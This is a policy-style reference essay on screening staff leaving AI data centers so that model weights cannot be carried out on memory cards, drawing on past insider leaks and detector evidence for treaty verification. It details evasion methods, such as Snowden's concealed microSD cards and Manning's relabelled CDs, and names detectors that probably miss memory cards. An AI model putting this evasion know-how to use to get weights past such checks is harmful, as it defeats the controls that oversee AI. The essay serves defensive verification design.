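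In October 2006, police answering a call at a mobile home in Los Alamos found classified documents from the national laboratory there, some on paper and some on a USB drive. A 22-year-old archivist, who had scanned old documents in a vault for one of the laboratory's contractors, said she had taken them home to catch up on work. She later pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and received probation.

The archivist had a clearance and worked in a secure area. That November, the Energy Department's inspector general reported that the laboratory had left open some computer ports that people could use to copy classified files and had failed to lock some racks of classified computers. Blocking the port would probably have stopped the copying but not the removal of paper documents, and the last chance to catch those was at the exit. In 2007 the department proposed fines totaling $3.3 million against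 the university and the laboratory's new operator.

In all three cases the laboratory had a physical barrier around its secrets and had cleared most of the people inside, but it knew much less about what they did there. The 2006 case is the closest to an AI data center, because the archivist needed only a few minutes with an open port and left with something that would fit in any pocket. Nobody at the laboratory noticed, and the police found the files by chance.

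### Manning and Snowden

Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, worked in a secure room at a base near Baghdad in 2009 and 2010. She copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables and sent them to WikiLeaks, which published most of them. By her account, she brought in rewritable CDs labeled as music, erased the music and wrote the documents in its place. She later moved the Iraq and Afghanistan reports to a memory card and took it on leave to the United States.

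The room had restricted entry, and Manning had the clearance to be there. But the computers in it could write to discs, and her colleagues were used to seeing music CDs. A guard checking bags would probably have found a CD labeled "Lady Gaga" and would most likely have handed it back. To catch it, the guard would have needed either a complete ban on discs or a computer to read them on.

Afterward the Pentagon concentrated on the computers. By March 2011, it had disabled writing to removable media on about 88% of the machines on its secret network. The other 12% could still write to it because people needed to do so for their work. Such exceptions are hard to avoid and tend to go to the people who could do the most damage.

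In 2013 Edward Snowden was a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, where he had worked as a systems administrator. The House Intelligence Committee later estimated that he took 1.5 million documents. The NSA had guards, badges and limits on portable drives. But administrators often have to move files between systems, and officials told reporters that some administrators were allowed to use portable drives.

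In his 2019 memoir, Snowden wrote that he copied the documents onto microSD cards and carried them past the guards inside a Rubik's Cube, in a sock or in his cheek, where he could have swallowed one if necessary. He had also given cubes to colleagues so that the guards would get used to seeing them. These details come only from his own account, but each step is plausible, and the method would be the same for model weights.

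The NSA responded to the leak by requiring two people for some sensitive tasks. The IAEA, which recommends a similar rule for nuclear material, warns that the rule stops working when the two become friends or careless, and advises managers to rotate the pairs. In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA had completed only some of its planned improvements. The agency had not consistently locked its server racks, the same lapse that inspectors had found at Los Alamos ten years earlier. It also couldn't show how many people had been allowed to transfer data before the leak, because the spreadsheet listing them had become corrupted.

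That August, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another contractor who had worked at the NSA. He had been taking classified material home for about 20 years. Agents seized about 50 terabytes of digital material, not all of it classified. Any checks he went through on thousands of trips through the door didn't stop him.

These cases show that a trusted and moderately careful person can get storage media out of some of the world's most secure buildings. We can't use them to estimate how often bag checks work, because the government doesn't publicize every case in which a guard stops an employee or an employee decides not to try.

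### Teixeira and the order to detect devices

Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit on Cape Cod. From 2022 he shared classified information, much of it about the war in Ukraine, with online friends on the chat service Discord. At first he typed out what he had read, but later he took printed documents home and photographed them. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison in November 2024.

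The Air Force inspector general published the official findings in December 2023. Teixeira worked in a secure facility and had a top secret clearance, but on night shifts he and his colleagues could be alone for hours, and nobody controlled what they printed. Supervisors had seen him looking at intelligence he didn't need and had told him to stop. Some members of the unit withheld some of what they knew because they feared security officials would overreact. The Air Force disciplined 15 people. Supervision and print controls failed, and paper then got through the exit in a bag.

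Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a review after the arrest and issued new instructions on 30 June 2023. According to Joint Base San Antonio, the instructions included a review of how the department accredits and manages the places where it handles classified information. Military Embedded Systems reported that Austin also told the department to "program for" systems that detect electronic devices in all its SCIFs, and in similar rooms for its most secret programs, by 30 September 2024.

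In Pentagon usage, to "program for" something means to put it in the budget plans. A unit could therefore meet the deadline without having installed any detectors.

Progress since then is hard to measure because, as of late 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published how many of its rooms have a working system. Townhall's *The Quiet Threat Undermining US Defense From Within* (November 2025) described the rollout as slow and inconsistent. It is weak evidence, since it is an opinion column arguing for more detectors and some of its wording resembles the marketing of a company that sells them. The safest conclusion is that the order has been partly carried out at best.

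The order also doesn't fit the leak very well, because Teixeira took out paper, which no electronic device detector would have picked up. The systems that Townhall recommends scan for wireless devices, so they could detect a phone that somebody forgot to leave in a locker. They would not detect a phone that is switched off, or a memory card like the microSD cards Snowden used, which has no radio.

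An AI data center could still use these detectors to keep phones out, since a phone is both a camera and a storage device and most people carry one. This would remove the most convenient way to copy something on impulse, but a person who plans to take model weights would choose a memory card.

### When the site itself wants the drive to leave

Exit searches at nuclear and classified sites are meant for people who act against their employer, as Manning, Snowden and Teixeira did. Staff accept the searches as a condition of the job, and notices at the door remind them of this. Anyone who refuses can lose access and probably the job. The employer, the guards and the government all want the material to stay inside.

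At an inspected AI data center, the host may want someone to carry a storage drive out. Blocked ports and two-person rules then fail, as they would at an SL5 site whose managers ordered the copying. The person who keeps the inventory can remove the drive from it. The guard at the gate may have instructions to let a certain engineer through, or the metal detector may have its sensitivity set too low to detect anything smaller than a laptop.

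The IAEA has considered some of these tricks, though as the work of individuals. Its insider guide says that the detection level of a radiation portal may be easy to alter, and that this weakness may therefore need correcting even if the consequences seem acceptable. Separate IAEA guidance describes an insider's capabilities in terms of access, authority and knowledge, and counts managers and even inspectors as possible insiders. A host company's management has more of all three than any single employee, since it can enter every room, give orders to the guards and read the security plan it probably wrote.

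Under the IAEA's safeguards system, inspectors verify that states aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. They measure the material, compare it with the state's records, put seals on containers and review footage from their own cameras. These checks don't depend on searching workers. The agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as its working figure for what a first bomb might take. If that much disappeared from a well-measured stock, the measurements would no longer match the records.

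AI inspectors could apply the same method to chips, which they can count, but not to weights, because copying them doesn't make anything go missing from the inventory. Nuclear practice is an awkward model for an AI agreement because the exit searches that protect nuclear material from thieves rely on an honest operator, and the system for dishonest governments depends on the material being impossible to copy.

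Nuclear exit practice is therefore most useful when the violator does not run the gate. If a lone engineer wants to save a forbidden model, the host's guards have good reason to search properly, and inspectors could learn a lot from the nuclear rules on testing detectors and keeping searchers independent. If a company is hiding a run from its government, the government could put its own officers at the exit. If the government is behind the run, everyone with legal authority to search people at the gate works for the side that wants the drive to get out.

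## Can a scanner find a memory card on a person?

Existing machines can find a phone in somebody's pocket fairly reliably, and can probably find most pocket solid-state drives. There appears to be no public, independent figure for how often any method detects a memory card. Published tests used phones, metal objects or explosives as targets, so an estimate for cards has to rest on physics, makers' claims and comparison with those targets.

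### What each device offers a detector

A microSD card consists mostly of silicon, plastic, thin copper tracks and gold-plated contacts. It has no battery and normally no radio. A USB stick adds a circuit board and usually a steel connector. A pocket solid-state drive contains more of all these materials. A phone is the easiest of these to detect because it has a large battery, several radios and small magnets in its speakers.

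Most scanners measure one physical property and sound an alarm when the signal passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection probability and the false alarm rate. A scanner that sounded an alarm for everyone would detect memory cards too, so a claim that a scanner can detect them means little without the false alarm rate.

### Walk-through metal detectors

A walk-through metal detector generates a magnetic field and detects how objects interact with it, according to NIST. The field alternates, which drives small electric currents through any metal inside the arch. Those currents create their own magnetic field, which the detector picks up.

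For two objects of the same shape and metal, a metal detector's signal falls at least with the cube of their length, so an object one-tenth as long gives a thousandth of the signal or less. A microSD card is about a tenth as long as a phone, and its metal is in thin, separate layers. A USB stick gives a stronger signal because of its steel connector, and a sensitive archway should easily detect a pocket drive, especially one with a metal case.

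A walk-through metal detector can meet the published standards without being tested with a memory card. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research arm of the US Justice Department, has a standard for these detectors that sorts test objects into large, medium and small, and adds a set of innocuous items, according to the Office of Justice Programs. A newer document, *Standard Performance Specifications and Test Methods for Walk-Through Metal Detectors* (2022), covers every kind of metal contraband that people carry.

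Manufacturers' claims are also little help in judging whether a scanner can detect a memory card. CEIA's *SMD 601 PLUS*, a product page for one of the most sensitive archways on sale, advertises the detection of razor blades and bullets. CEIA's *SMD 600 Plus* offers an add-on for finding phones. Even a small razor blade is a continuous piece of steel, unlike a memory card.

Thorough testing takes time because the signal changes with an object's position and angle. According to Security Magazine, a NIST team cut the full test of an archway from almost 9,000 hours to 66 by dropping redundant procedures. A test with a few models of memory card would be far shorter, and any government could run it.

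An archway metal detector is quick because people walk through it, but its false alarm rate depends on what they are wearing. The American nuclear guide from 1980 called for a rate of no more than 1%, but that was for a detector that had to find 100 grams of metal. A detector sensitive enough to find a memory card would probably react to belt buckles, zippers and underwired bras, so staff would have to change into metal-free clothing to keep the alarms manageable.

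### 28 alarms at the Royal Canadian Mint

An archway metal detector can work and still not stop a theft if the follow-up search fails, as happened at the Royal Canadian Mint in Ottawa. Everyone leaving the Mint's secure area had to pass through a metal detector. Canadian Coin News' *Former Mint refinery operator stuck with five charges following ongoing theft* reports that one refinery operator set it off 28 times between 15 December 2014 and 2 March 2015. Each time, a guard checked him with a hand-held wand, found nothing and let him go.

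The mint employee was stealing gold. A judge convicted him in November 2016 and later sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. According to the Court of Appeal for Ontario's *R. v. Lawrence* (2018), the gold was worth C$165,451 at the time of the crime, and he received about C$130,000 for what he sold. The theft came to light when a bank teller, not the mint, became suspicious of his large deposits and noticed where he worked.

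The meadowlakeNOW report adds that tests showed the wands were not sensitive enough for the job, and that he set off the archway more often than any other employee without a metal implant. RCI's *Update the man with the golden bum* (2017) reports that the evidence was mostly circumstantial, since nobody had seen him take the gold, and that the mint has since improved its security.

The mint in effect required two detectors to agree before it stopped anybody, so the detection probabilities of the two steps multiplied. If the archway caught 90% of thefts and the wand confirmed 10% of those, for example, the pair would catch only 9%. The nuclear guide avoids this by sending the person through the same detector again. A follow-up check has to be at least as sensitive as the first detector, or it will clear people whom the first detector correctly flagged.

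Guards could also have counted the alarms. At a false alarm rate of 1%, someone who leaves once a day should set off the detector about once in 100 working days. Twenty-eight alarms in eleven weeks was far more than chance would explain. However, counting alarms helps only against repeated thefts.

The pieces of gold weighed 210 grams each, at least 200 times as much as a microSD card.

### Ferromagnetic detectors

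A ferromagnetic detector is usually a slim pole that people walk past. It emits nothing, but senses the small change in the surrounding magnetic field when iron, nickel or another magnetic material moves by. It doesn't respond to metals such as aluminum and gold. The magnets in a phone's speakers give a strong signal, and the steel in a USB connector gives a weaker one. A memory card may contain no magnetic material beyond a trace of nickel under its contacts. The signal also falls with the cube of distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to an eighth.

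This is the only walk-past technology whose makers specifically advertise that it detects memory cards. In Shephard Media's *West 2018* (2018), a director of the manufacturer Metrasens said its Proscreen 500 looks for the magnetic signature of "recording devices, like phones, USB drives, SD cards". He gave no detection probability, and his claim may not extend to microSD cards, which are several times smaller than full-size SD cards.

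Independent evidence comes from prisons. A 2016 article by Joe Russo in Corrections Today reports a test, funded by the National Institute of Justice, in which officers at a medium-security prison in Pennsylvania used four hand-held detectors to search cells for hidden phones. The ferromagnetic detector found 56% of the phones and gave false alarms on 38% of permitted electronics and 76% of other objects.

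Those results are poor, but the test was unfair to the device, which was designed for searching people, because cells are full of metal. CJTTEC's *Cellphone Contraband Detection Using Portable Ferromagnetic Detectors in a Correctional Environment* describes a later test that came closer to what inspectors need. Evaluators at a Utah prison put phones and small magnetic objects on different parts of the body and repeatedly moved them past two detectors. Officers then used the detectors for 30 days. The evaluators measured detection, false alarms and the number of people who could pass, but only corrections and law enforcement staff may see the results.

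Keeping such figures from smugglers is sensible, but it means that some parties negotiating an AI agreement would not know how well the scanners perform.

### Millimeter-wave body scanners

The scanners at many airports use millimeter waves, radio waves a few millimeters long. The waves pass through clothing and reflect differently off skin and solid objects. *Radiation protection aspects in full-body scanners*, from Germany's radiation protection office (BfS), distinguishes passive scanners, which detect the body's natural radiation, from active ones, which emit their own. Millimeter waves don't ionize atoms, so the dose limits for X-rays don't apply.

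These machines respond to shape and material, so they can find plastic as well as metal. A phone or pocket drive is large enough to stand out, but a memory card is close to the limit of what they can resolve. Airport scanners use wavelengths of roughly 4 to 12 millimeters, and an image can't show much detail finer than half a wavelength, which is 2 to 6 millimeters. A microSD card measures 15 by 11 millimeters, so it would be about two dots wide on the coarsest machines and about six on the finest.

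Buttons and folds in clothing are also about the size of a memory card, and they were a main cause of false alarms in early trials. More than 800,000 people tried the scanners at Hamburg airport between September 2010 and July 2011. The German interior minister praised their detection performance but said they raised too many unnecessary alarms, according to Good Morning America. ProPublica's *Sweating Bullets* put the German false alarm rate at 54% and listed folds in clothing, buttons and sweat among the causes. ASIS International's *Full body scanning report* (2012) gives false alarm rates of 23% to 54% for tests in France and Germany, and quotes an executive of L-3, which made the scanners, who blamed outdated software.

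These rates are old, and the software has improved. Norman (2015) reported in *More than 100 L-3 security scanners to be deployed at German airports* that Germany was ordering more than 100 L-3 scanners. But one way to cut false alarms is to set the software to ignore anything the size of a button. That suits an airport, which is looking for weapons and explosives. A data center would need the software to flag objects that small, which might bring back some of the old false alarms.

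False alarms also slow screening. L-3 advertised a scan of 1.5 seconds, but GIT Sicherheit's *Airport security hands up* estimates that false alarm rates of up to 70% in the first trials could limit a scanner to 60 to 90 passengers an hour, or 40 to 60 seconds each. Newer models don't require people to stop. Frankfurt airport began evaluating one in 2023. Fraport, the airport's operator and a partner in the trial, says the scanner works through jackets and coats and needs fewer follow-up checks, but it gives no error rates.

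### X-rays and diamond mines

A transmission X-ray scanner sends a weak beam through the whole person and records what comes out on the other side. Dense or thick objects absorb more of the beam and leave a shadow. Unlike the methods above, it can therefore show objects inside the body as well as on it.

Diamond mines have used this technology on their own workers for decades. De Beers developed a scanner called Scannex in the early 1990s, mainly to deter theft by mine employees, according to *Advanced security imaging technology* (Port Technology International, 2012), an article about De Beers's technology unit. Mines face much the same problem as an AI inspectorate, because a diamond can be as small as a memory card and very valuable, and a metal detector can't find it.

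Mining Weekly's *Scanners to combat diamond theft at Debswana mines* reports that the mining company Debswana decided to install ten of the machines at four mines in Botswana for 42.7 million rand, or about 4.3 million rand each (somewhat over $400,000 at the time). A company spokeswoman said that physical searches weren't finding all the stolen diamonds, according to *X-ray tech to curb theft at Botswana mines* (Maramwidze, 2013). Engineering News' *Scanner radiation concerns nothing but 'scare stories'*, an account of a tour that De Beers gave to journalists, reports that a scan takes less than ten seconds and was meant to replace strip searches.

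A scanner that can detect diamonds should have a fair chance of detecting memory cards. Diamond is carbon, which absorbs X-rays weakly, and the silicon and copper in a card absorb them better. But a card is only about a millimeter thick, so its shadow may be fainter than that of a large rough diamond. Its rectangular outline would help an operator who was looking for it. A pocket drive or phone should be obvious. None of these sources gives a detection probability or a false alarm rate, even for diamonds.

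### How much radiation would a worker get?

Regulators measure dose in sieverts, a unit that accounts for harm to the body. The usual limit for members of the public is 1 millisievert (1,000 microsieverts) a year. The *General guidelines with regard to Cabinet and Conveyor Belt X Ray Scanners* (2019), from South Africa's health products regulator (SAHPRA), take this limit from the International Commission on Radiological Protection. Radiation workers have a higher limit, but computer engineers aren't radiation workers, so the public limit is the natural choice for data center staff.

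The American standard for X-raying people for security, ANSI/HPS N43.17, is stricter. It allows 0.25 microsieverts per scan for general use and up to 10 for limited use, with a cap of 250 microsieverts a year for any one person at a facility. The number of scans a person may have follows directly:

scans per year = annual cap ÷ dose per scan

The American cap allows 1,000 scans a year at 0.25 microsieverts per scan, but only 25 at 10 microsieverts. Someone scanned on leaving once a day, 230 working days a year, would receive 58 microsieverts a year from the lower-dose scans, about what they receive from natural sources in nine days. The higher-dose scans would give them 2,300 microsieverts, more than twice the public limit. Each daily scan would have to deliver less than about 1.1 microsieverts to keep the yearly total under the American cap.

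The dose also depends on the settings. The Government of Canada's *Whole body X-ray transmission security scanner radiation protection guidance* gives a current of 1 to 1.5 milliamperes and a scan time of 8 to 16 seconds for the common models in Canada. The amount of radiation is proportional to current multiplied by time, so at the same voltage the highest combination would give three times the dose of the lowest. Small, faint objects generally need a clearer image, which takes more radiation, so a site looking for memory cards would have reason to use the higher settings. That would be acceptable during a challenge inspection of a few days, when each person would have only a handful of scans, but it might not be acceptable as a permanent measure.

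Such scans may be illegal even at a low dose. Slides from an IAEA (2020) conference on radiation safety list the imaging of mine employees among the non-medical uses that raise regulatory questions. The agency's basic safety standards generally treat X-raying people to detect theft as unjustified, but are more permissive when the purpose is national security. Debswana needed approval from Botswana's radiation inspectorate. An AI inspectorate would need similar approval in every host country, and would have a better case if the treaty described the purpose of the scans as international security. IEC's *Radiation protection instrumentation* (2024) is the current international standard for the machines.

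Bags are much easier to scan than people. They have no dose limit, so a baggage scanner can produce a sharper image. SAHPRA considers the exposure too low to damage the items inside, so a host would have little basis for objecting that the X-rays would ruin its drives.

### Semiconductor and radio detectors

Memory cards contain very little metal but plenty of semiconductor material, which a nonlinear junction detector is designed to find. The detector sends out a radio signal at one frequency. The semiconductor junctions in a chip distort it and send back faint signals at two and three times that frequency, which the detector picks up. This works even when the device containing the chip is switched off or has no battery.

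In the Pennsylvania prison, the junction detector was the best of the methods that could find a switched-off phone. Its detection probability was 94%, and it gave false alarms on 28% of non-electronic objects and 33% of permitted electronics. Metal parts that touch loosely or have corroded can produce a similar signal, which may explain the false alarms on non-electronic objects. The officer had to hold the detector within about seven inches of the phone, and finding it took up to seven minutes on average.

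Searching a person who is standing still with empty pockets should be quicker than searching a furnished cell, with less background interference. The detector would still react to an electronic badge, a car key, a smartwatch or a hearing aid. Whether it would find a memory card is uncertain. A card contains many junctions, but its wiring is so short that it picks up and returns radio signals weakly. The prison test used only phones, so its results may not apply to a card, which is a few hundred times lighter.

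The same test included two radio detectors, which pick up a phone's own transmissions. They found every phone that was making a call, from as far as 125 feet away, with no false alarms. They found nothing when the phone was off, and would also miss a card or drive that has no radio.

### Dogs

Police forces and prisons use dogs to look for memory cards. *Cell Phone Detection Canines for Contraband Interdiction in Correctional Settings* (Shaffer, Russo and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with staff who run dog programs in ten American states. As many as 80% of states reportedly use dogs to find phones in prisons, and several agencies have also trained theirs to find hard drives, USB sticks and microSD cards.

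Detection dogs often start training on triphenylphosphine oxide (TPPO), a chemical in the coating of circuit boards. The Connecticut State Police and a state chemist identified it by heating storage devices and analyzing the vapors. The dog learns to find the smell for food or a toy, then moves on to real devices. *Investigating Odor Signatures of Electronic Storage Devices* (2025), a conference talk, explains why training on real devices matters. A 2017 study that sampled the air around devices at room temperature found several chemicals common to memory cards and USB sticks, but no TPPO. The talk concluded that storage devices have a characteristic smell, and that the chemicals a laboratory detects depend on how it takes the sample.

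Dogs sniff unheated devices, so they may be relying on something other than TPPO. Another chemical that trainers use, hydroxycyclohexyl phenyl ketone, is present in storage devices but also in other electronics. A dog that knows only one pure chemical may not recognize it in a mixture. The review *Canine Olfaction* cites an experiment in which 87% of dogs trained on an ingredient of explosives missed at least one of four mixtures that contained it.

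In Security Today's *Police Are Training Canines to Sniff Out Electronics* (2018), a Connecticut instructor says that only about one dog in 50 has a strong enough nose for the work, because electronics smell fainter than drugs or bombs. Some dogs have succeeded, including a Labrador named Bear, who found a flash drive in a 2015 criminal case. Frank and Furton (2020), in *The Detection of Volatile Organic Compounds (VOCs) Released From Mass Storage Devices*, note that investigators had searched the home and missed it. They also say that training methods vary greatly and that scientists have done little to validate the practice.

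No controlled test of dogs on people carrying memory cards appears to be public. In the nearest comparison, *Explosive detection canines in the field*, Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025) tested 56 teams of working dogs and handlers at three American sites. The standard requires correct alerts on at least 90% of the targets and false alerts on fewer than 10% of the other items. No team met it. The best team alerted correctly on 88% of the targets and falsely on 6% of the other items, while most teams alerted correctly on 50% of the targets or less. In one trial the false alert rate was 13% to 15%.

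Some of the details raise concerns about using dogs at a data center. At one site, the teams found a particular explosive in taped boxes only 5% of the time on the first day but 67% on the second, which suggests that they did badly mainly because they hadn't practiced with sealed boxes. The dogs also often alerted to anti-static bags, probably because trainers store explosives in them, and data centers are full of these bags. The evaluators knew where the targets were and could have unintentionally given the handlers hints, so the true performance may be even lower. According to a list from Surrey Police, Britain's NPSA has separate guidance on why to test dogs "double blind", with nobody present who knows the answer.

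The larger problem is that the smell of electronics lingers. Shaffer and colleagues report that dogs will alert to an empty pocket that recently held a phone. Massachusetts therefore considers phone dogs unsuitable for searching its prison staff, and Florida dropped its program after inmates received tablets. At a data center, nearly everyone carries a phone to work and some people handle drives all day, so a dog might alert to most of the shift, correctly detecting the smell each time. A dog would be more useful for searching a room, a car or a row of coats, particularly where nobody normally keeps electronics.

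### Searching by hand

In a pat-down, a guard feels for shapes through clothing. A phone or pocket drive is hard to miss, while a USB stick takes more care to find. A memory card is as small and stiff as a clothing label or a button, so an ordinary pat-down could easily miss it. Asking people to empty their pockets and put their coats and shoes through a baggage scanner would leave the guard with less to check. More thorough searches find more, but they take longer and involve undressing, which the diamond mines wanted to stop.

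After 60 days with the detectors, the prison officers in Pennsylvania tended to dismiss the junction and ferromagnetic models because a careful manual search would probably find a phone just as quickly. They were talking about searching cells, where an officer can take everything apart. Nobody seems to have published how often guards find a memory card on a person, and the rate would depend heavily on how tired, hurried or embarrassed the guard was.

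Companies are now selling combinations of these methods to data centers. In February, Orion Entrance Control launched an automated entry room that checks people for weapons and "digital-media", according to SDM's *Orion DataGuard Helps Operators Standardize Secure Entry Practices* (2026). The announcement does not specify the smallest item the room can detect, the detection rate or the false alarm rate. A buyer could get a first estimate of both rates in an afternoon by sending a volunteer through 30 times with a memory card and 30 times without one.

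The ratings for each device in the table are estimates based on the physics and tests above. They assume that the person's pockets are otherwise empty.

| Method | Phone | Pocket drive | USB stick | Memory card | Intrusiveness | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through metal detector | Good | Good | Fair | Poor | Low | Good for metal objects, none public for cards |
| Ferromagnetic detector | Good | Fair | Fair | Doubtful | Low | Maker's claims; one weak public test on phones, a better one restricted |
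| Millimeter-wave scanner | Good | Good | Fair | Doubtful | Medium | Old airport trials, none public for cards |
| Transmission X-ray | Good | Good | Good | Fair | High, with a radiation dose | Long use in mines, no public error rates |
| Junction detector | Good | Good | Fair | Uncertain | Medium | One independent test, on phones in cells |
| Dog | Good | Fair | Fair | Uncertain | Medium | Individual finds, no controlled test on people |
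| Pat-down | Good | Good | Fair | Poor | High | Officers' opinions, no public figures |
| Search with undressing | Good | Good | Good | Fair | Very high | No public figures |

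## What personnel screening could inspectors ask for?

Inspectors could ask for anything from a headcount at the gate to a hand search of everyone who leaves. Published proposals for AI agreements give little guidance on how far to go. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Seven provide for on-site inspectors and six for challenge inspections, but the comparison has no category for checks on people.

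The ladder in this table is therefore original to this reference, and it starts with the least intrusive demand. The last column shows whether inspectors would need more rights than they have under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

| Demand | What it would catch | Main costs | Departure from the chemical weapons rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count and log of people leaving | No drives, but it shows who left and when | A camera and an observer at each exit | Not for filming; yes for a duty to record names |
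| Declarations of storage media that people carry out | Forgetful staff, and liars if a drive turns up later | A few minutes of paperwork per drive | Yes as a duty; no if the host volunteers |
| Lockers and a ban on personal devices | Phones, and copying on impulse | Lockers, loaned phones, complaints | Yes as a duty; no if the host volunteers |
| Scanning by the host's guards while inspectors watch | Most phones and pocket drives, perhaps some memory cards | Scanners, queues, second searches | Yes as a duty; no if the host volunteers |
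| Scanning by the host's guards of people whom inspectors pick at random | The same items, on a share of the people | Shorter queues, some resentment | Yes as a duty; probably not if the host agrees |
| Scanning by inspectors | The same items, and no guard can wave a courier through | Trained inspectors, foreign officials screening staff | Yes, and the host may not be able to waive the exemption for people |
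| Hand search | Most pocket drives and USB sticks, some memory cards | Privacy, time, private rooms | Yes, with the same doubt |

### Logs, declarations and lockers

A log of departures becomes much more useful when inspectors can compare it with the data center's own records. If the storage system shows that somebody read 1.5 TB of model weights at two in the morning, and only three people left before dawn, inspectors can interview those three. Cankaya proposes something similar in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where verifiers would continuously monitor who enters or leaves a data center and which devices they interact with inside. Scher notes that companies already check badge and key logs to catch employees secretly working a second job.

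A declaration would give a drive's serial number, capacity, carrier, destination and purpose. A dishonest host could lie on the form, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues that mandatory reports are useful even when they are false, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. Syria, for example, told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration. Syria had also stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed the building that the IAEA suspected of housing a secret reactor. Similarly, a form that described a drive as "today's training update" would look suspicious if the site's power records showed no training that day.

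The idea of lockers and a device ban comes from rooms used for classified work. Scher suggests that researchers at high-risk organizations could be required to work in such rooms, or in other secured environments, without their personal devices. This is meant to stop them from doing banned research in secret, but the same lockers would also help with screening at an exit.

The ban would need an amnesty, since people forget what is in their bags. Anyone who found a memory card in their coat before reaching the scanner could put it in a locker and go home without being questioned. A nervous courier could use the amnesty too, which would be good because the card would stay inside the facility.

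### Who controls the scanner

The three kinds of scanning in the table can use the same machine. They differ in who chooses the people to scan and who responds to an alarm.

If the host's guards both choose who is scanned and run the scanner, the host can send its courier through while the scanner is on a less sensitive setting. Inspectors who are watching can make this harder by asking for tests, in which they could give a volunteer a memory card at a time they choose and see whether the guards find it. If inspectors also choose who is scanned, the host can no longer keep its courier out of the scanner, but a guard could still ignore the alarm. Only having inspectors run the scanner prevents that, and a host would find this arrangement the hardest to accept.

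The closest published proposal to an exit check for storage media is in a footnote by Baker and colleagues, who describe a separate facility where the verifying side would analyze the host's sensitive data. Someone the host trusts would monitor people as they left to make sure they carried out only permitted storage devices. The people being checked work for the verifiers, so the check protects the host's secrets, not the inspectors' evidence. Baker and colleagues accept that someone might get around it, for example through bribery. The closest proposal for inspector-run checks on the host's staff is the clause in the 2025 draft treaty that lets officials inspect people leaving a site.

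The equipment is cheap by the standards of the AI industry. Five X-ray scanners would cost a little over $2 million at the price Debswana paid for scanners at its diamond mines. That is about the price of 64 H100 chips. Staff time costs more over a long period. If 500 people each lose a minute a day, the site loses more than eight working hours daily.

### What random checks would catch

Suppose that 500 people leave a site each day. Inspectors pick a share *s* of them at random, and screening finds a drive on a person who carries one with probability *d*. If *k* people are each carrying a drive, and their chances are independent, then:

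chance of catching at least one carrier = 1 − (1 − s × d)^k

For a single carrier, this is *s* times *d*. The table shows a few cases with a 5% false alarm rate. The values of *d* are illustrative because nobody has published a reliable figure for memory cards.

| Share screened | Detection probability | One carrier | Five carriers | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 41% | 5 |
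| 20% | 90% | 18% | 63% | 5 |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 41% | 25 |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 97% | 25 |

Screening everyone with a scanner that finds one card in ten catches no more cards than screening a fifth of the people with a scanner that finds half, and it causes five times as many false alarms.

The 41% chance of detection assumes five carriers, but the violator decides how many to send. A single card can hold a whole model, so one carrier is enough, and that person has a 90% chance of getting through in the first case. Sending five people would make it almost certain that a copy got out, but it would also make inspectors four times as likely to find one. A host that wants to keep its secret would therefore send one person. The formula also slightly overstates the chance of detection with five carriers, because they may all use the same hiding place. If the scanner would find either all of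 the cards or none of them, the chance of catching somebody falls from 41% to 34%.

Random sampling works far better for chips than for people. Baker assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Even if there were 2.5 billion chips in the world, inspectors could have a 90% chance of catching a violation by examining between 58,000 and 580,000 of them a year. This works because, as Baker notes, sampling suits violations with a large number of forbidden items and not vastly more permitted ones. If there were only one courier among 500 people, inspectors would need to screen 450 of them to have a 90% chance of even selecting the courier.

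False alarms are also a problem. Screening everyone at a 5% false alarm rate leads to about 25 follow-up searches a day, which would take a little over four hours in total at ten minutes each. If there is one courier that day and the scanner has a 50% chance of finding the card, only about 2% of alarms will be real. Guards who have just cleared 40 innocent people will probably not search the next person very carefully.

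The selection has to be fair to both sides. If the host picks, it can leave out the courier. If inspectors pick freely, the host may suspect them of singling out its best engineers to learn about them. Instead, each side can bring a sealed list of random digits from 0 to 4 and reveal one digit per person at the exit. If the two digits add up to 0 or 5, the guards screen that person. This happens one time in five, and neither side can control it alone. The draw should take place once the person can no longer turn back. Otherwise, a courier who is selected could return to the office and try again later.

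### At the gate or at the server room

Inspectors could improve these odds by screening fewer people more thoroughly. Most people on a large campus never go near the storage servers. Suppose 40 of the 500 work in the server hall and each leaves it four times a day. Screening all 160 exits at the hall door, with the same scanner as before, would raise the chance of finding a single carrier from 10% to 50% and cause about eight false alarms a day.

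The scanner could be a low-dose X-ray machine. Four scans a day at 0.25 microsieverts each add up to 230 microsieverts over a working year, just under the American annual cap of 250.

Baker reports that in some inspections under START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors could stand at the exits of the site and of certain buildings within it, and could inspect objects that came out. Baker suggests that AI inspectors do something similar at rooms they have not yet inspected, to stop the host from moving chips from room to room ahead of them. This would also work for drives if inspectors could search people as well as boxes.

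The check could go in the vestibules that Thiergart and colleagues require at facilities built to the draft SL5 Standard. Avellar and Grunewald describe another tool that nuclear inspectors use to guard stored items. It combines cameras with laser scanners to create a virtual perimeter and detect unauthorized movement. They propose it as a safeguard against faked video in remote inspections of chips. If set up around a row of storage servers, it could show that somebody had approached at an odd hour, but probably not that they had plugged in a memory card.

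Screening people only at the server room has a big weakness, because an engineer may be able to copy a model without going in. At many companies, engineers work in another building and reach the servers over the network. If a computer there has an open USB port and permission to read the weights, even a perfect check at the server room door would miss the copy. Inspectors would first need to know which rooms have access to the weights. The IAEA handles a similar problem by requiring states to submit the design of their nuclear facilities, including floor plans, which inspectors then verify on site. For AI facilities, inspectors would also need a plan of the network.

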